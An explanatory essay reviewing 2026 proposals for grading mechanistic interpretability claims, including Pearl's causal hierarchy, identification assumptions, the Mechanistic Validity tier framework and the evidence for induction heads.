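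By extension, a probe would rank with brain imaging, and ablation and patching with damage and stimulation. This ranking fits the evidence that networks can contain information they don't use, but it doesn't help much in comparing one serious study of a network with another. Interventions are rare in human brains, where researchers depend on injuries, surgery or stimulation that is safe enough to use, but they are routine in networks, so most claims about mechanisms are already based on one. The original claim about where GPT-2 XL looks up facts and the later objections to it all rest on interventions. To choose between them, researchers have to look at how the prompts were corrupted, what else the intervention changed and which alternatives could have produced the same result. A hierarchy based on the type of study leaves out all three, so the recent proposals for grading claims about networks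 use more detailed criteria.

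## Schemes for grading claims about mechanisms

Between February and June 2026, researchers proposed at least four ways to judge claims about mechanisms in networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of a claim with the method behind it. Lin and Liu check whether researchers have stated their assumptions. Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, sorts claims into tiers. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing claims in public after publication. A paper can do well under one proposal and badly under another. For example, researchers who state their assumption that their patch opens no dormant route have reported their work properly, but the assumption may still be false.

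### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation. It has three levels of question:

1. **Association.** Do A and B go together?
2. **Intervention.** Does changing A change B?
3. **Counterfactual.** In this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question from the next. Suppose researchers are studying why a model refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from the activations, they have found an association. If they replace the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have found the effect of an intervention. What change would have made the model refuse a particular request it answered is a counterfactual question. *What's your Use Case?*, an earlier paper, also used this hierarchy to divide interpretability claims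 into parts that need different tests.

The difference between the last two levels is easiest to see when the model's output is random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of choosing "Mary" as its next word and a 40% chance of choosing "John". Ablating a head changes these chances to 45% and 55%. The intervention question is how often the ablated model outputs "John", and the answer is 55% of the time.

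Now suppose the intact model has just output "Mary", and we want to know whether it would have output "John" in the same case if the head had been ablated. If the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "Mary" when the number is below the probability of "Mary", the number must have been below 0.6. The ablated model would choose "John" only if the number was also at least 0.45. The numbers from 0.45 to 0.6 make up a quarter of the range from 0 to 0.6, so the answer is 25%. Someone who had saved the number could answer yes or no.

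In patching studies, researchers usually report an average over many prompts, such as how far the logit difference moves when they replace a head's activation. Joshi and colleagues hold that this result supports a claim about the replacement's average effect on prompts of that kind. Researchers often go further and call the component "the mechanism", which suggests that the behaviour requires this component and that no other would do. Joshi and colleagues class the claim that a behaviour requires a component as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without that component.

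Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Researchers infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, changing the variable. The other two require a structural model, which is an account of what the variables are and how each depends on the others.

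### What rerunning a network settles

This argument applies better to patients than to networks. A network's background conditions are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers. Researchers can record all of these and hold them fixed in a rerun, and the network's weights serve as the structural model. The rerun therefore shows what the network would have output on that prompt, without averaging.

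Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. They define a counterfactual output as the one an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. They also say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

But rerunning answers only counterfactual questions that specify the change exactly. Several questions that interest researchers don't:

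- **What if the head had not done its job?** The answer depends on whether researchers replace its output with zero, a mean or its output on another prompt.
- **What if the head had been missing but the rest had worked as usual?** Researchers can let the later layers recompute or hold them at their original values. The two choices give the total and the direct effect, which can differ a lot.
- **What if the network had taken Mary for the repeated name?** This question is about what an activation means. A patch answers it only if it changes that information and nothing else.
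- **What if the network had been given a different prompt?** Researchers have to run that prompt to find out.

Rerunning also can't show that a mechanism is the only one that fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues call this separate problem an identification gap. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and differ only in how they respond to a magnet. Likewise, two accounts of a network may agree on every intervention researchers have tried but differ on one they haven't. For networks, this gap is usually a bigger obstacle than the step from average effects to single cases, because researchers can easily get the result for a single prompt but may not know which variable they changed.

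### Wording that goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often published claims are worded more strongly than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (54%). In 12% it was two levels higher, as when researchers use a probe and write that the model "encodes" something. The mismatch was about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

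A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the claims separately. They agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models were probably trained on much of the same research, so they could make the same mistakes.

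The result depends on how readers interpret ordinary words. An author who writes "the circuit" may only mean the circuit that the paper describes. When Joshi and colleagues discounted the claims that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell from 54% to 47%. Their coding rules are also debatable. They count causal scrubbing as counterfactual evidence but interchange interventions as interventional evidence, although researchers usually score both by averaging over many pairs of inputs. The rate measures how strongly a reader could interpret the claims, and Joshi and colleagues themselves warn against citing it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

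### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu grade the reporting of claims about mechanisms, using an idea from econometrics. Researchers in that field who claim that one thing causes another normally state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the data would support the claim. In a neural network, if patching a component changes the answer, concluding that the network normally uses that component requires the assumption that the patch opened no dormant route. Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification", meaning here that measuring the patch's effect more precisely doesn't test that assumption.

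They ask researchers to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them
- for each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false

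Sparse autoencoders show why stating assumptions could be useful. Researchers who treat the features found by an autoencoder as the model's real units have to assume that there is one correct dictionary of features. Lin and Liu cite Leask and others, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. If earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which of those papers' conclusions to reconsider.

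Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. For the first, they chose ten papers by hand, including several well-known ones, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what the inference assumed, and three partly did so. The two papers that kept such scores separate from causal claims were mainly about how methods fail. Since the papers were not a random sample, these figures can't show how common the practice is in the field.

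Some of the codes are questionable too. Lin and Liu recorded that Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects had no test that could have counted against its claims, but its completeness test did count against the proposed circuit. That test checks whether the circuit includes every route to the answer, which is one of the assumptions Lin and Liu would have them list. Lin and Liu also fault them for not engaging with the problem of parallel routes raised by Makelov and colleagues, whose paper came out later.

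In the second audit, two people separately coded 30 papers using only the title, the abstract and details such as the venue and year. Again, they coded no paper as having a dedicated section. This result was almost guaranteed, because an abstract will rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. It shows that the assumptions are missing from the part most people read, but it adds little to the first audit's finding about full papers.

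The coders also often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same code 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.26 here, so the coders achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. That value implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used a score in place of an assumption. The number of such papers was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

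The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts. A more serious worry is that researchers might copy a standard list into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine statements. Even a careful statement of assumptions doesn't show how strong the evidence is, which the next scheme is meant to grade.

### Five tiers and two other verdicts

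The home page of Mechanistic Validity lists no authors, and the site's outline of the framework was last updated on 16 May 2026. The framework's verdicts on particular circuits are its writers' own judgement, not the result of an independent review.

The framework divides the evidence for a claim into five kinds of validity. *Construct* validity concerns whether the claimed mechanism is well defined, and *internal* validity whether it causes the behaviour. *External* validity concerns whether the result holds under other conditions, *measurement* validity whether the numbers are reliable, and *interpretive* validity whether the explanation follows from the evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five tiers. Each one requires everything in the tiers below it, plus the following:

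| Tier | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined mechanism, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the mechanism changes the behaviour more than ablating random components of equal size, and the effect is substantial |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour, ablating it affects other behaviours much less, and the result recurs with reliable measurements |
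| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also appears with new kinds of prompt or in another model size |
| 5. Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and researchers have tested where the mechanism stops working |

Two other verdicts are outside this order. A claim is *underdetermined* if two or more accounts fit the evidence about equally well. The framework's example is the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names. The circuit might keep track of which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever is at a fixed distance. Researchers could find out which by using prompts where the two accounts predict different names. A claim is *disconfirmed* if a prediction fails, if the effect is an artefact of the method, or if the supposed mechanism can't be separated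 from something else.

The weakest kind of validity determines the tier. If the evidence of kind i would allow a tier no higher than cᵢ, the claim's tier is at most

min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅).

A claim that would reach tier 5 on four kinds of validity but has unreliable measurements therefore stays in tier 1, though its average would be 4.2. The rule is sensible for flaws that undermine everything else, because running many experiments doesn't help if their measurements can't be trusted. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives a similar reason for starting with construct validity. If researchers define a mechanism only as whatever components their search returned, later tests have nothing independent to confirm.

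New evidence can also lower a claim's tier. For example, a tier 5 claim drops to tier 4 if researchers refute one of its numerical predictions or discover unexplained components.

### The evidence for induction heads

Induction heads are one of the framework's main examples of a well-supported mechanism. They are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" occurs in a text and "Harry" occurs again later, an induction head attends to the word after the first "Harry" and raises the logit of "Potter".

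In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. A single-layer transformer can't do this, because its heads can't use each other's output.

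In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens better because it can use the earlier text. They measured it as the model's loss, or prediction error, on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 between these positions, the score is −0.4. They gave six lines of evidence:

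- **Timing.** In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models showed neither change.
- **A changed design.** They altered the attention heads so that each could combine information about a token and the one before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the sharp improvement, and it came earlier in deeper models.
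- **Ablation.** In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.
- **Broader behaviour.** In larger models, some heads that continued repeated random tokens also matched words with similar roles, for example across translations of a sentence.
- **Weights.** In small models, they could explain from the weights how the heads work, and why the same mechanism might also match similar tokens as well as identical ones.
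- **Continuity.** Many measurements followed the same pattern in small and large models.

Olsson and her colleagues described their evidence as causal for small models without MLPs and correlational for larger models. Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but this is weak evidence on its own because many things change at once early in training. Changing the model's design gave better evidence, since it altered when induction heads could form and in-context learning shifted with them. But the new design might also have improved in-context learning in other ways.

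In 2024, Crosbie and Shutova tested larger models directly by ablating a few percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, choosing those that behaved most like induction heads. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near the level of guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function vector* heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. Across 12 models, ablating function vector heads harmed in-context learning from a few examples more than ablating induction heads did, particularly in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. This could explain why induction heads appear just as in-context learning improves, even if other heads account for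 much of that learning in the finished model.

The induction circuit that Shi and colleagues examined also had mixed results, passing two of their three strict tests.

There is good evidence that many transformers contain heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it. The claim that these heads produce most in-context learning in large models is much less well supported, and it depends on how researchers measure in-context learning.

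### Three claims compared

Mechanistic Validity gives the following verdicts on three of the best-known claims. The last column is an assessment against the framework's own requirements:

| Claim | Tier | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 heads | 2, "approaching" 3 | Nobody has tested whether ablating it spares other tasks, and its score depends on the method |
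| Induction heads | 3, and the strongest candidate for 4 | The verdict doesn't separate copying repeated text from in-context learning in general |
| A one-layer network adds modulo 113 by using angles | 5 | The account fits most of the MLP neurons closely, but not all |

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* explains the verdict on indirect objects. It credits the circuit for its large effects, for weights that fit the roles of the heads, and for a coherent account of the steps. The main gap is evidence that the circuit is specific to this task. To get that evidence, researchers would have to ablate the circuit and measure performance on another task, such as matching verbs to their subjects. They would also have to ablate the other task's circuit and check that the network can still identify indirect objects. Only one of the twelve cells in the case study's table for such results is filled.

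That cell in the case study wrongly says that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 87%. In fact, 87% is the share that remains when researchers keep the circuit and ablate the other heads. If the network has backups, the other heads might also do well without the circuit, so the drop from ablating the circuit can't be inferred from this figure. The word "approaching" also conflicts with the framework's rule that no claim can lie between two tiers.

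The verdict on induction heads is too vague about which claim it grades. Tier 3 or 4 is defensible for copying repeated text, since the evidence comes from weights, training and ablation. Tier 2 seems more appropriate for in-context learning in large models, because the ablations show that induction heads matter on some tasks but not that they are sufficient.

The modular addition claim is the strongest of the three, because researchers could run the network on every possible input and compare its weights with the formulas. But tier 5 requires a complete account, and the neurons that don't fit closely leave a small gap. The verdict applies only to the network Nanda and colleagues studied, since other networks learn the Pizza algorithm instead.

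Claims fall into different tiers partly because some are harder to test than others. It is easier to explain everything in a one-layer network with one task than in a twelve-layer language model. The tiers measure how complete the evidence is for each claim, not the quality of the research or the importance of the finding.

The other schemes hardly distinguish the claims about induction heads, indirect objects and modular addition. All three rest at least partly on interventions, so they fall on the same level of Pearl's hierarchy. Lin and Liu's ten papers included the original study of indirect objects but not those of the other two.

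### Auditing after publication

A newly published test can make a verdict outdated, so Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers continue to review claims. It would collect results that seldom become papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. They cite a forum comment by a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. Readers who rely on the published paper would probably never see that comment.

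Researchers could also use the platform to record which results and assumptions a claim depends on. Suppose a company relies on a circuit because of its faithfulness score, which depends on mean ablation. If someone then shows that the score falls under another ablation method, the platform would lower the claim's rating and alert everyone who follows the claim. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could trace these dependencies and estimate each claim's probability, with people checking the results.

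Lan and colleagues want researchers to suggest guidelines on the platform, argue about them with evidence and revise them as methods change. They want the guidelines to be minimal and say that nobody should treat them as a definitive checklist. In reply to people who think practical success is enough, they argue that success also needs a definition. A method that steers a model well on one benchmark may fail in use if the benchmark left out important cases.

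The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't recruited them yet. Checking other people's work brings little recognition, so they suggest public profiles that credit reviews and partial results. They also consider using voting and verified experts to filter comments. These could keep out spam, but a popular claim might survive because few voters want to question it. The estimated probabilities would have a similar weakness, since they depend on weights that people or AI systems assign.

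### Tiers or a list of separate results

Researchers could list the results of each kind of test and leave readers to weigh them, instead of assigning a tier. Bradford Hill treated his nine considerations for medicine this way. The approach suits mechanisms that differ greatly, but without a common standard, two readers can reach opposite conclusions from the same list, and someone who favours a claim can emphasise the tests it passed.

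Tiers make claims easier to compare and show what is missing. Each verdict in the framework includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the scope of the claim and the main thing needed to reach the next tier. For the indirect-object circuit, the verdict shows that the next experiment should measure other tasks. Tiers may also discourage exaggeration. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, most circuit studies of one model and task belong in tier 2 or 3, and researchers don't need to claim more for their work to be worth publishing.

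The boundaries between tiers are partly arbitrary. To reach tier 3, a circuit must reproduce the behaviour to within a tolerance that the researchers state. A circuit that recovers 87% of the behaviour passes if they allow a shortfall of 15% but fails if they allow only 10%.

Fixed requirements also suit some mechanisms better than others. Tier 2 requires a substantial loss when researchers ablate the mechanism. The claim that the name movers in GPT-2 small normally write the answer might never reach tier 2, because backup heads hide most of the effect of ablating the name movers. Measurements of what the name movers write support the claim much better than the ablation does, but they can't make up for the unmet requirement.

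Researchers who aim for a tier may also choose the easiest tests that count toward it. For tier 3, a result has to recur across at least two of three things: prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds. Researchers could vary only the templates and seeds, even though the choice of ablation method made a large difference for the indirect-object circuit.

Mechanistic Validity sorts claims into five ordered tiers, which amounts to a ranking, although its home page says that the framework does not rank circuits and instead shows which kinds of evidence are present. People will probably quote the tier without the details. But a claim with one serious flaw and a claim with hardly any evidence can both end up in tier 1, even though the first may need only one new experiment and the second needs a whole research programme. Researchers could keep this difference visible by publishing the five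 separate assessments first and giving the tier only as a summary. They could also list the rival explanations that remain and explain why they consider any requirement unsuitable.
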